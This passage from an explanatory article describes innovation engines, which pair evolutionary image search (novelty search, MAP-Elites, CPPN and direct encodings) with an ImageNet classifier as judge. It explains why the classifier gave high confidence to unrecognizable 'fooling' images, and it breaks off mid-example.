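# Innovation engines: evolving images with a deep image classifier as the judge

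## What was the innovation engine meant to do?

An innovation engine is a computer program that combines an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps producing variations on a stock of designs, with a deep neural network, whose scores determine which variations the program keeps. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune proposed the idea in 2015 and tested it on images. In their experiment, small evolved networks generated the images, and a second network, already trained to recognize photographs, scored each image for a thousand categories, such as bananas and basketballs. Some of the high-scoring images resemble the category they scored highly in, but many don't look like anything a person could name.

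The innovation engine was meant to produce more than pictures. In an interview for Vice's article *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations*, Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, compared the project to evolution on Earth, a single process that produced jaguars, hawks and humans. He hoped that such an engine would one day supply a wide range of solutions to problems like robot locomotion, chip design or the shape of an airplane wing. He and his colleagues thought a neural network was the missing part because evolutionary algorithms had run into trouble without one.

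### How a search gets stuck

Evolutionary algorithms imitate breeding. Every candidate has a genome, a set of numbers or a small structure from which the program builds the candidate, such as a picture or a walking gait. A fitness function scores how well each candidate does. The program keeps the candidates with the higher scores, copies their genomes with small random changes (mutations), builds and scores the offspring, and repeats the process. It doesn't need a theory of why one candidate beats another. The steps that lead to the score don't all have to be mathematically smooth either, so a candidate can pass through any software before it is scored. Lehman, Risi and Clune give this as one reason for combining evolution with deep networks in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*.

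A fitness function usually measures how close a candidate is to a goal. A program that keeps only improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change to the current best candidate lowers its score even though far better candidates exist elsewhere. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a two-legged robot learning to walk. The first robots all fall over. A fitness function that rewards distance will favour the one that falls the farthest, and its offspring will get better at lunging, which probably never turns into walking.

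Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when a reasonable algorithm that follows the objective will not reach it in a reasonable time. They expect deception to become more likely as goals become more ambitious, because the stepping stones, the intermediate designs that bring the goal within reach, need not resemble the goal. For example, to get out of a Chinese finger trap you first push your fingers further in, which would lower your score on a measure of progress.

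Earlier remedies made similar candidates compete only with one another, broke a hard goal into a graded series of easier ones, or pursued several goals at once in the hope that one would keep improving when another stalled. Lehman and Stanley grant that such methods work on some problems. But they object that the methods are still guided by the objective, and that extracting more information from an objective does little good if it leads the search in the wrong direction.

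An example with pictures is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images much as people breed dogs or horses. According to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), a visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, got a new generation from them, and continued for as long as the results stayed interesting. Each image came from a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The vast majority of images these networks can draw are shapeless blobs, yet visitors found thousands of interesting ones, including a skull. The site set no target, and visitors often had no particular picture in mind.

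Researchers later took images from Picbreeder as targets and tried to evolve them directly. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports that these attempts failed, that adding a search for diversity helps, and that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, works well on a CPPN of fixed layout. So the pictures could be reached, but evolving towards a single target was a poor way to do it.

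### Rewarding novelty instead

Lehman and Stanley responded by dropping the objective. Their algorithm, novelty search, first described in 2008, rewards a candidate for behaving unlike anything the search has produced before. A robot that falls over in a new way is rewarded however little ground it covers. Once the search has exhausted the ways of falling, only robots that stay upright for a while are rewarded, and some eventually walk, even though the program doesn't set walking as a goal.

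The program first describes each candidate's behaviour x in some fixed form, for instance the spot where the robot ended up. It then finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier novel finds. The novelty of x is its average distance to those neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ_1) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

Here μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour of x. A large ρ means that x lies in a region the search has rarely visited. If ρ exceeds a set threshold, x enters the archive, which lowers ρ for later points near it. The experimenter chooses k by trial and error. *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), which applied the method to deep networks on a maze task, used 25.

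Lehman and Stanley argue that a search without a goal need not wander forever, because the task limits what can happen. Many genomes make the robot finish at the same spot, and the search counts them as one behaviour, so the space it has to fill is far smaller than the space of genomes. They also grew their robots' controllers from small networks to larger ones, so simple behaviours appeared before complicated ones. In both of their test problems, a two-legged walker and a maze with dead ends close to the goal, novelty search did significantly better than the same algorithm with an ordinary objective. They chose the maze because it is deceptive, and they acknowledge that the method is not a panacea.

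Novelty search depends on the function dist, which a person has to write. Lehman and Stanley recommend the method for problems where an intuitive description of behaviour exists and where the domain restricts what a candidate can do. A robot on a floor meets both conditions, but pictures meet them much less well. The obvious distance between two pictures compares them pixel by pixel, and if the genome can set every pixel freely, a search that maximizes this distance can easily succeed by producing static.

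Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of novelty. Suppose an image has 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 1, for a total of 196,608 numbers. Two frames of random static are about 181 units apart (the square root of a sixth of 196,608), and this distance hardly varies between pairs. The thousandth frame is therefore almost exactly as novel as the second, and the search never runs out of new frames, even though they all look the same to a person. Two photographs of the same hawk, one shifted slightly to the side, can also be far apart, although nobody would call the second a discovery.

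### Letting a network measure the difference

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed replacing the handmade distance with a deep neural network. A network that can tell churches from mosques has to respond to something more abstract than the brightness of single pixels. If novelty is measured by the network's responses, two frames of static should count as nearly the same, while the first image of a church should count as new. Rumsey's master's thesis, *Procedural Content Generation via Diversity Engines* (2020), builds on the proposal and sums up its aim as discovering the "interestingly new".

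DeLeNoX (Deep Learning Novelty Explorer), which Liapis and colleagues presented in 2013, had already used a neural network to define novelty. They used it to design spaceships for two-dimensional arcade games. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) is the online edition of their paper. In each round, novelty search produces a batch of ships, and then an autoencoder trains on the batch. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. The next round of novelty search uses those numbers to describe each ship and measures the difference between two ships as the distance between their descriptions. The process needs no labels, and its measure of difference changes with the ships it has found.

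Rumsey traces both DeLeNoX and the innovation engine to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of creativity, which holds that people find something beautiful or interesting while they are still getting better at compressing it in their minds. The theory fits the problem of static fairly well, because random noise has no pattern to learn and so never becomes interesting. It also explains why people would lose interest by the hundredth near-identical church, when they have nothing more to learn from it.

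The long-term innovation engine would do something similar on a larger scale. The University of Oslo (2024), where researchers built a version that makes sounds, says the engine should learn to classify the things it has seen so far, then seek to produce new types of things, all without labelled data. Each new type would join the known ones, so the next would have to differ from it too. The process is not limited to pictures, and the 2015 proposal also considered software, robot controllers and physical components, as well as art. Clune told Vice that a real breakthrough would come from unsupervised learning, in which a network finds structure in unlabelled data. At the time, supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, mostly worked much better.

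So the three researchers built something simpler, which Rumsey calls version 1.0. They used a pre-trained image classifier unchanged and treated each of its thousand categories as a niche. MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), kept the best image found so far for each niche. Lehman and colleagues explain that the best image was the one the classifier placed in that category with the highest confidence. They describe the engine's limits using terms from Margaret Boden, a philosopher of creativity. It shows exploratory creativity because it searches a very large space of images, but not transformational creativity, because its criteria for what is interesting are fixed and it cannot discover categories beyond the original thousand.

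Later writers do not always distinguish the proposed engine from the one that was built. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* describes the engine as novelty search that follows distances in a pretrained classifier's internal representation, which is close to the original proposal. Rumsey lists both novelty search and MAP-Elites among the algorithms used in the image experiments. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) gives a definition broad enough to cover all these versions, in which a search for diversity is combined with learned representations that both define the space of behaviours and evaluate quality. In the MAP-Elites version, one fixed classifier does both.

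That simplification reintroduced objectives. "Score as high as possible for banana" is an ordinary fitness function, and the program has a thousand of them. The hope was that pursuing a thousand goals together would work differently from pursuing one alone, because the best image for one category might be a stepping stone to another. Lehman and Stanley had discussed using several objectives among the older remedies for deception. They note that a search stuck on one objective can sometimes still progress on another, but that having several objectives does not make a search immune to deception.

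### What the classifier's score measures

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs, and its standard benchmark has 1,000 categories of objects, structures and animals. They range from broad, like banana, to as narrow as a single breed of dog.

A classifier starts training with random internal weights. It scores each photograph for every category, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the correct label's score relative to the others. After a great many photographs, the network also does well on new ones. AlexNet, which made the approach famous in 2012, has 8 layers and 60 million adjustable parameters. No one gives the network a definition of a banana, so it learns whatever features separate photographs labeled "banana" from those in the other 999 categories. These need not be features of the object itself. Lehman and colleagues give the example of fish,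 which nearly always appear in photographs with water around them, so a network may not recognize a fish without a blue background.

The raw scores, known as logits and written z_1 to z_1000, can be any numbers. A last step, the softmax, converts them into confidences that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With only three categories and raw scores of 8, 3 and 2, the exponentials are about 2,981, 20 and 7, which add up to about 3,008. The first category gets 2,981/3,008, or about 99%, and the other two share the rest.

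Only the differences between the raw scores matter, so scores of 0, −5 and −6 give the same 99%. A category can therefore get a high confidence by scoring well above the others, even if the image does not closely resemble it. With a thousand categories, the winner needs a large lead to reach 99%, about 11.5 in raw score if the other 999 are tied. The classifier also cannot answer "none of these". The nearest it can come is to give every category about 0.1%, and nothing in the formula makes it do so when the image is meaningless.

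### Two ways to a high score

A recognizable image here is one that people assign to its target category under a stated test. An exploit, or fooling image, is one that the classifier places in a category with high confidence but that people do not recognize as that category under the same test. Both definitions include the test because people's answers can depend on it. Someone looking at an orange disc with a few dark curves may well say yes if asked "Is this a basketball?", but might call it the sun if given no hint.

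In their companion paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also evolved CPPN images with an ImageNet classifier as the source of fitness. The paper focuses on images that the classifier labels with high confidence but people cannot recognize. It also points to Picbreeder images that both people and classifiers recognize. CPPNs can therefore draw recognizable things, but a search that rewards only confidence may not find them.

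An image that scores 99% for banana may look like a banana, or it may contain features the classifier learned to rely on in photographs of bananas, arranged in a way that means nothing to a person. MAP-Elites keeps either kind because it compares only the confidence scores, so a thousand exploits could have the same total score as a thousand recognizable pictures. The innovation engine was meant to find images that are new in interesting ways, so its success depends largely on the proportion of each kind, and people have to look at the images to determine that.

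## How does the image version work, step by step?

The image version repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. The program copies a stored genome, mutates the copy, draws the picture the mutated copy describes, and has the classifier score the picture for every category. No person looks at the pictures while the search runs.

The images the search can find depend heavily on how a genome describes a picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried two kinds of genome: a small network that computes colours and a plain list of pixel values.

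### A network that draws

The small network is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). To draw a picture, the program feeds the network the (x, y) coordinates of each pixel in turn and paints the pixel with the colour that comes out. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 65,536 such steps. Each pixel's colour depends only on its position and the network, not on the pixels around it.

Three numbers describe the colour. Hue is its position on the colour wheel, which runs from red through green and blue back to red. Saturation is how vivid the colour is, where zero is grey. Value is how bright it is, where zero is black.

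Inside the network are nodes joined by weighted connections. Each node adds up the signals that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes the sum s through a function. An ordinary neural network tends to use the same function throughout, but a CPPN mixes several, and each leaves its own mark on the picture:

- Sine repeats as s grows, so it produces stripes and other repeated patterns.
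- The Gaussian, a bell curve such as exp(−s²), has the same value at s and −s, so it produces mirror symmetry.
- The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, rises from a low level to a high one, so it can separate two areas with a fairly sharp edge.
- The linear function passes s on unchanged and produces gradual shading.

A small example shows how a formula becomes a picture. Put (0, 0) at the centre, let x and y run from −1 to 1, and compute the brightness as

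brightness = exp(−x²) · (1 + sin 6y) / 2

At the centre, exp(0) is 1 and sin 0 is 0, so the brightness is 0.5. At (1, 0), exp(−1) is about 0.368, and half of that is 0.184. The brightness at (−1, 0) is also 0.184, because x enters the formula only as x². For the same reason, any two points at the same height and equally far left and right of the centre have the same brightness, so the picture has mirror symmetry. The sine part varies from top to bottom and gives two bright horizontal bands, which fade towards the left and right edges.

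The formula multiplies its two parts to keep the arithmetic short, whereas a node adds its inputs. The symmetry holds either way, because if x reaches the output only through a Gaussian node centred on zero, the rest of the network receives the same signal for x and −x.

A small change to the formula changes the whole picture in an orderly way. Replacing 6 with 12 gives four bands instead of two, and replacing x with x − 0.3 moves the brightest part off centre. Each of these mutations alters a single number and changes nearly every pixel, but the result is still a picture of fading bands. An encoding in which one element of the genome can affect many parts of the result is called an indirect encoding. According to *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, such encodings improved regularity, performance and evolvability (roughly, a design's capacity to yield useful variants) in earlier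 work.

A new CPPN has no hidden nodes between its inputs and outputs. Each of its three outputs is therefore a function of a single weighted sum, ax + by + c, which is constant along parallel straight lines. So a first-generation picture can't contain a disc, only ramps and straight stripes, which may run in different directions for hue and brightness.

Mutation adds nodes over time and changes the weights, connections and node functions. Two hidden Gaussian nodes, one fed by x and the other by y, are enough to make a roughly round bright spot, because near the centre exp(−x²) + exp(−y²) is close to 2 − (x² + y²), which depends only on the distance from the centre. A sigmoid at the output can give the spot an edge. A few sine nodes could then put lines across it, and the result would begin to look like a ball or another round object.

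Starting with small networks encourages the search to try simple, regular images before complicated ones. Picbreeder's networks also started small, so the skull its visitors bred and the images the classifier selected come from the same kind of genome. The main difference between the two searches is who or what chose the images.

### A genome that lists every pixel

In a direct encoding, each element of the genome specifies one independent part of the result. Here the genome stores the hue, saturation and value of every pixel, each as a whole number from 0 to 255. A 256 by 256 pixel image therefore needs 196,608 numbers. These start with random values, so the first images look like coloured static.

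To mutate such a genome, the program first chooses which numbers to change. At the start, each number has a 10% chance of being chosen, so a child differs from its parent in about 19,661 places. The program then changes the chosen numbers with polynomial mutation, a standard operator, at a fixed strength of 15.

The operator makes small changes more likely than large ones. In its usual form, it draws a step δ between −1 and 1 with probability density

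P(δ) = ((η + 1) / 2) · (1 − |δ|)^η

and adds δ times the width of the permitted range to the old number. A larger η makes large steps rarer. If the strength of 15 is η, as is usual, the average size of δ is 1/(η + 2), or 1/17. On a scale from 0 to 255, that is an average change of 15. A mutation therefore makes thousands of slight adjustments, scattered over the image with no relation to one another. To produce the bands of the CPPN example, tens of thousands of numbers would have to change in a coordinated way.

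The 10% chance halves every 1,000 generations. Large early changes explore widely, and smaller later ones can refine an image without wrecking it. But *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports running the direct encoding for 20,000 generations, and over that span the repeated halving nearly stops the search. If the schedule held to the end, the expected number of altered values per child fell as follows:

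| Generations completed | Chance that a given number mutates | Expected changes per child |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 19,661 |
| 5,000 | 0.31% | 614 |
| 10,000 | 0.0098% | 19 |
| 15,000 | 0.00031% | 0.6 |
| 19,000 | 0.000019% | 0.04 |

In the last thousand generations of the direct-encoding runs, only about one child in 27 would differ from its parent, usually in one number of one pixel. These runs had four times as many generations as the CPPN runs, which lasted 5,000, but they did much less than four times as much searching. Any comparison of the scores has to allow for this.

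The encoding also affects how to interpret the finished images. A CPPN tends to produce symmetrical, repetitive images whatever the classifier rewards. When a champion shows the same motif twenty times, the repetition may have raised its classifier score, or the encoding may have made repetition hard to avoid.

### The loop

Both encodings use MAP-Elites, with one niche for each ImageNet category. The best image found so far in a niche is its champion, and every champion can become a parent:

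```text
create a first batch of genomes at random
draw and score each one, and fill the archive by the rule below

repeat for the chosen number of generations:
    repeat for each child in the batch:
        parent = a champion picked at random from the archive
        child  = a copy of parent with random mutations
        image  = draw(child)
        p[1], ..., p[1000] = classifier(image)

        for each category i from 1 to 1000:
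            if p[i] > record[i]:
                record[i]   = p[i]
                champion[i] = child
```

The archive stores the genomes as well as the scores, because later children are bred from the genomes. The classifier receives only the finished image, not the genome.

The algorithm picks parents without regard to their scores, so a champion with a confidence of 0.02 is as likely to breed as one with 0.99. It selects for higher confidence only in the last three lines, where it discards any child that doesn't beat the record in at least one category, even if the child comes second in all of them.

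The image version of MAP-Elites differs from the general form. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* describes an archive whose cells stand for measurable features of a design. For example, a user who wants fast robots might divide the archive by height and weight, and the algorithm would look for the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest short, light one, and so on. A robot has one height and one weight, so each child belongs in exactly one cell and competes only with that cell's occupant.

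An image has no such fixed place, because the classifier gives it a confidence in every category. Each child therefore competes in all thousand niches and may win none, one or several. Some cells in a robot archive can stay empty, for instance because no robot of that height could weigh so little. In the image archive, the first picture fills every niche and stays in each until a better one replaces it. According to *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, when the researchers later retrained the classifier, they took 2,000 images from each ImageNet run, half from the first generation and half from the last. That fits an archive whose niches are all filled from the start, although many of the first thousand images may be copies of the same few pictures.

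The record score in each niche can only rise, which helps the overall result. But it also means that an image that exploits the classifier is never replaced by one that a person would prefer but the classifier scores lower. If meaningless stripes hold the banana niche at 0.99, a plain drawing of a banana that scores 0.95 cannot replace them. The drawing would survive only if it beat the record in another category, where it would be filed under the wrong name.

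### One child in an archive of three niches

Consider just three of the thousand niches. The champion for starfish has a confidence of 0.40, the champion for baseball 0.10 and the champion for bagel 0.30. The program picks the starfish champion as a parent, mutates it and scores the child:

| Niche | Record before | Child's confidence | Record after | Champion after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Starfish | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | the parent |
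| Baseball | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | the child |
| Bagel | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | unchanged |

The child's three confidences add up to 0.60, and the other 997 categories account for the remaining 0.40. The child scores lower than its parent for starfish and far below the record for bagel. But it doubles the record for baseball, so it replaces the old baseball champion in the archive. The parent keeps the starfish niche.

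This is called goal switching, which means that a descendant of one niche's champion becomes the champion of another niche. The term comes from the 2015 work on innovation engines. Suppose the program later picks the new baseball champion as a parent, and one of the offspring scores 0.60 for baseball. The archive then contains an image that the classifier labels a baseball with fair confidence, and whose grandparent was once the starfish champion.

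Single-class evolution is a separate search that optimizes the score of only one category. A search for starfish that keeps only improvements would have discarded this child, since 0.35 is less than 0.40. A search for baseballs would have kept the child but would probably never have produced it. The parent's baseball score can't have been above 0.10, or the parent would already have held that niche, so a search that bred only from its best baseball would have had no particular reason to keep the starfish picture as a parent.

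By this definition, a switch need not lead to better images or involve a large leap. The algorithm treats the thousand image categories as a plain list, unlike a grid of robot heights and weights, where some cells are neighbours and others are far apart. A switch from one breed of spaniel to another therefore counts the same as a switch from starfish to baseball, although the first may need only a slight change of texture. A large number of switches could mean that the search keeps finding unexpected stepping stones, or that many of the categories are near-duplicates.

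### How many niches one image can hold

Early in a run, a single image can hold many niches because the records are so low. With a thousand categories, the average confidence is 0.001, and an image needs little more than that to lead in a category where no other image has scored well. As the records rise, a single image can hold fewer niches, because the softmax makes its confidences across all categories add up to 1.

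An image's confidence scores across all categories cannot add up to more than 1, so it can score above 0.5 in only one category. An archive in which all thousand records exceed 0.5 must therefore contain a thousand different images. More generally, an image can score above 1/k in at most k − 1 categories, which means at most nine above 0.1 or 99 above 0.01.

The program cuts ten crops of 227 by 227 pixels from the full image. Five come from the centre and the four corners, and the other five are their mirror images. The classifier scores each crop, and the program averages the ten confidences for each category. Each crop's confidences add up to 1, so the averages do too, and an image can still score above 0.5 in at most one niche.

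Averaging over the ten crops makes the test somewhat harder to pass by luck. For an average of 0.99, no crop can score below 0.90, even if the other nine score 1. The pattern has to score well even when it is shifted by up to 29 pixels or flipped left to right. This is easier for symmetric images. If the left half of an image exactly mirrors the right half, each flipped corner crop is identical to the unflipped crop from the opposite side, so the ten crops contain only five different pictures. A CPPN can produce this symmetry with the right Gaussian node, and the flipped crops then add no further requirement.

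The limit affects categories differently. An image that looks equally like two breeds, say a Japanese spaniel and a Blenheim spaniel, cannot score above 0.5 for either, however doglike it is. For one breed to reach 0.99, its raw score must exceed the other's by at least about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, and by more if any third category has some of the probability. A few distinctive features may be enough for a high score in a category that resembles nothing else in the list.

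The thousand images in the archive need not look different to a person. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* refers to earlier research in which changes too slight for a person to see changed a classifier's answer. Evolution could in principle have filled the archive with near-copies of one picture, each altered imperceptibly to suit a different category. The softmax prevents a single image from scoring high in many categories at once, but it sets no minimum for how different the images must look. Any visible variety has to come from the encoding, the classifier's learned features and the history of the run.

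### The reported settings

The judge was the trained version of AlexNet supplied with Caffe, a software package for neural networks. It was trained on the 1.3 million photographs in the 2012 ImageNet benchmark. On test photographs, its top answer was wrong 42.6% of the time, compared with 40.7% for the original AlexNet. More accurate networks existed, but the researchers chose this one because it was well known and publicly available, and they didn't expect a somewhat better classifier to change the results.

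They also ran a smaller version of the experiment on MNIST, which has 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. In this version, the judge was LeNet, an older and smaller network with an error rate of 0.94%, and the archive had ten niches, one for each digit. This was a quick check on whether their findings held for another network and dataset.

| Setting | ImageNet, CPPN | ImageNet, direct encoding | MNIST |
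|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | AlexNet from Caffe | AlexNet from Caffe | LeNet from Caffe |
| Niches | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Image size | 256 × 256, colour | 256 × 256, colour | 28 × 28, greyscale |
| Score | average over 10 crops | average over 10 crops | confidence for the digit |
| Independent runs | 5 | 5 | 50 shown for the CPPN |
| Generations | 5,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| Starting point | networks without hidden nodes | random pixel values | as for ImageNet |

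All these settings and the mutation scheme for the direct encoding come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* and its supplement. Neither document gives the number of children per generation or the CPPN mutation rates, and the paper refers readers to the published code for its parameters.

The missing batch size makes it hard to compare how much computation different runs used. A generation in MAP-Elites is a batch of children that the program scores together. Over 5,000 generations, the classifier would examine half a million images with batches of 100, or five million with batches of 1,000.

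According to *Fooling Code*, the notes that accompany the software, one ImageNet experiment of 5,000 generations took about four days on 128 processor cores. That is about 69 seconds per generation, and about 12,000 core-hours in total for an archive of a thousand images. The digit experiment took around five minutes or less on an ordinary four-core machine. This difference helps explain why there were 50 runs for digits and only five for ImageNet.

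The software combined modified versions of Caffe and Sferes, a C++ framework for evolutionary computation. Robin's *Sferes2*, a wiki page at the University of Oslo, describes the framework's second version as the basis for an implementation of MAP-Elites and lists polynomial mutation among its ready-made operators. Most of the parts were already available, and the new step was to connect them.

The 2015 and 2016 innovation engine papers use the same basic design as *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, but they are separate experiments, so its run lengths and mutation rates shouldn't be assumed to apply to them. Their purpose is also different. According to *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, the 2015 work compared MAP-Elites with a separate search for each niche, to test whether searching all niches at once produces higher scores than searching one at a time.

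## How high did the images score, and why did the classifier accept them?

The CPPN images scored high in most categories. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, over five runs, and many champions reached 99.99%. The direct encoding did far worse, with a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it produced images that scored 99% or more in 45 of the thousand categories. The difference between the encodings is statistically significant (p < 0.0001 on a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two sets of scores by rank).

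A list of pixels can score well, despite the low figure for the direct encoding. The researchers also tried gradient ascent, a method without evolution that calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the confidence for one category, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it. Starting from the average ImageNet photograph plus faint noise, they reached 99.99% for the 20 example categories they show, though the results were still mostly unrecognizable. Random mutation rarely found such high-scoring images in the direct-encoding runs, but the shrinking mutation rate had almost stopped those runs long before they ended.

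To put the scores in context, the researchers ran the same kind of classifier on the 50,000 real photographs that ImageNet sets aside for validation. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives the medians:

| Images | Median confidence |
|---|---:|
| CPPN images | 88.11% |
| Photographs the classifier labelled correctly | 86.7% |
| All validation photographs | 60.3% |
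| Photographs the classifier labelled wrongly | 33.7% |
| Directly encoded images | 21.59% |

The comparison somewhat favours the evolved images, because each one is the best of a very large number of attempts, while nobody selected the photographs for their scores. But it still rules out the simplest defence, ignoring any answer below some level of confidence. A cut-off at 88.11% would remove half of the CPPN images, but also more than half of the photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

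High scores were even easier to get from the digit classifier. In fewer than 50 generations, every run with the direct encoding produced static images that scored 99.99% for all ten digits, though none looked like handwriting. CPPNs took only a few generations to reach the same score. By generation 200, the median score was 99.99% for both encodings.

The researchers moved to ImageNet partly because they suspected that the digit classifier was easy to fool because of its small training set. The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool with the direct encoding, but too much else had changed to attribute this to the size of the training set. A digit image has 784 pixel values to get right, compared with 196,608 for a photograph. A digit also competes with fewer categories. If all the other categories are tied, a digit needs a lead of about 6.8 in raw score to reach 99%, compared with about 11.5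 for an ImageNet category. The digit classifier also had more training images per category, about 6,000 against 1,300.

### What the high-scoring images look like

The evolved starfish image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, but a person wouldn't recognize a starfish in it without being told. The baseball image has red stitching on a white background, and the remote control image has a grid of buttons. Each image contains something found in real photographs of the object, and a viewer who knows the label can often work out what the classifier was responding to.

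Some images resemble their category once the viewer knows its name. The researchers list a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a digital clock, a bagel, a strawberry, a ski mask, a spotlight and a monarch butterfly. Several of these suit the encoding because a CPPN can produce much of their appearance with a few sine and Gaussian nodes. A fence is a repeated pattern, a keyboard is close to one, and a bagel is round and symmetrical. A starfish at an odd angle on a beach is much harder to write as a short formula.

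Unlike the CPPN images, the images from the direct encoding look like static. The classifier scored one as a lion and another as a motorcycle. The researchers say that in some cases a person who knows the category might make out a feature of it, but that nobody would name it unprompted. For both kinds of image, they judged for themselves what people would recognize and did not run a survey.

The search could produce very different champions without any explicit reward for looking different. The researchers published a selection of champions from the five runs. These images look strikingly different from one another, and their mean confidence is 99.12%. The researchers chose them to show the variety, so they don't represent a typical archive.

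Related categories did tend to have similar champions. In one run, one type of image scored high for three kinds of lizard, and another type for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Goal switching between closely related niches would have this effect. In a separate run, the champions were again similar within each group, but their designs differed from those in the first run. So the classifier accepts more than one design for the same category, and which one a search finds depends partly on its history.

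### Does repetition raise the score?

Many of the CPPN images repeat one element. The encoding could tend to produce repetition, or the extra copies could raise the classifier's confidence.

To test whether the repeated elements raised the classifier's confidence, the researchers removed some of them by hand from finished images and scored the images again. Confidence fell slightly in many of the images, so the extra copies had contributed to it, and the encoding alone does not account for them.

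A slight fall in confidence can correspond to a larger change in the raw scores. At 99.99% confidence, the odds in favour of the category are 9,999 to 1, and their natural logarithm is about 9.2. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the logarithm is about 4.6. An image that drops from 99.99% to 99% loses less than one percentage point of confidence, but half of its raw-score lead over all the other categories combined. A small drop near the top of the scale is therefore weak evidence that the copies hardly mattered.

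Repeated parts also appear in images made without a CPPN. Earlier work by Karen Simonyan and colleagues, which the fooling paper discusses, used gradient ascent on pixels and produced images with repeated parts, such as one with a fox's ears scattered through it. That method has no sine nodes, so they can't explain the repetition there. Lehman and colleagues later evolved three-dimensional objects with GoogLeNet, a more accurate classifier than AlexNet, as the judge, and got multiple copies of bananas, ice lollies and matchsticks. They attribute this to the classifier being more confident when it sees several copies.

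Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune conclude that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. They reason that a network that knew how a fox is put together should lower its score for an image with many pairs of ears, because such an image almost never occurs in nature. The argument is weaker for bananas, which grow in bunches, and matches, which come in boxes, because a network might correctly learn that several together make the label more likely. The removal test doesn't separate the two cases, since it shows that the copies raised the score but doesn't explain why.

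### Why dogs and cats scored low

Even with CPPNs, the images scored poorly in categories 157 to 286 of the ImageNet list, which the paper describes as dogs and cats. ImageNet has far more categories for dogs and cats than for, say, cars, because it treats each breed as its own category.

The researchers offer two explanations and say that both could be true. The first is that the classifier has learned dogs and cats unusually well. It was trained on a great many photographs of them and has to tell dozens of breeds apart, so it probably devotes more of its internal nodes to them. It would then be less overfit, meaning less dependent on accidents of the training photographs, and harder to fool. If so, larger training sets should make classifiers harder to fool in general.

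The second explanation is that the softmax makes it hard for an image to score high for one breed while it resembles others. Suppose an image gets raw scores of 8 for one breed of spaniel, 7.5 for another and 3 for something unrelated. The exponentials are about 2,981, 1,808 and 20, which add up to 4,809. The first breed gets 2,981/4,809, or about 62%, compared with 99% when the raw scores were 8, 3 and 2.

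The classifier's confidence in a breed falls as the number of competing breeds grows. If an image scores 3 higher for one breed than for each competitor, and we ignore all the other categories, the confidence is about 95% with one competitor, 67% with ten and 17% with a hundred. A bagel has few close competitors, so the same lead over the nearest one gives much higher confidence.

The two explanations predict different total scores for the champions across all dog breeds. If the softmax is the cause, a champion with 20% for its own breed should have most of the remaining 80% spread over other breeds. If the classifier really is hard to fool with dog images, the total for all breeds should be low too. Adding up the scores would be a simple test, but the paper does not report the totals.

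Lehman and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They also found specific dog breeds difficult, and they added niches for broader groups such as "dog", scored by summing the confidences for all the breeds in the group. The image with 62% for one spaniel and about 38% for the other would score more than 99% in the broader niche and stay in the archive as a possible parent. A later mutation might then separate the breeds. In ten short runs, the broader niches raised the average confidence, but a second change, which reduced the search time spent on unproductive niches, helped more.

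This fits the softmax explanation, since the added niches remove the penalty for resembling several breeds at once, but it doesn't settle the question. In the two long runs, one of which included the broader niches, evolution still often stagnated on single breeds. It also stagnated on objects with complicated shapes, such as a grocery store, so part of the problem may be that some things are hard to draw with a given encoding. And the three fluffy dogs with similar, high-scoring champions show that slight variations on one design can sometimes score highly for different breeds.

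The researchers suggest that, if the softmax is responsible, datasets with more categories could reduce fooling. More categories would lower the confidence, but a score that drops because two similar breeds share it isn't evidence that the classifier has become better at rejecting meaningless images. If an unrecognizable image scores 62% for one spaniel and 38% for another, the classifier still gives nearly all the probability to spaniels.

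### Telling categories apart without describing them

The researchers had hoped to evolve recognizable images, not to fool the classifier. They also thought the search might get stuck at low scores, or that the classifier might give unfamiliar images low confidence in every category. Instead, the classifier gave high confidence to images that they considered unrecognizable.

Their leading explanation is that AlexNet is a discriminative model. Such a model learns p(y|X), the probability of a label y given an image X. It never has to learn p(X), which is how likely such an image is to turn up at all. A generative model learns the joint probability of image and label, which contains both:

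p(y, X) = p(y|X) · p(X)

A made-up example shows what the first factor leaves out. Suppose there are only two categories, banana and basketball, and they are equally common. A certain strange yellow pattern would turn up in one in a billion photographs of bananas, and in one in ten trillion photographs of basketballs. The pattern is ten thousand times as likely among the bananas, so

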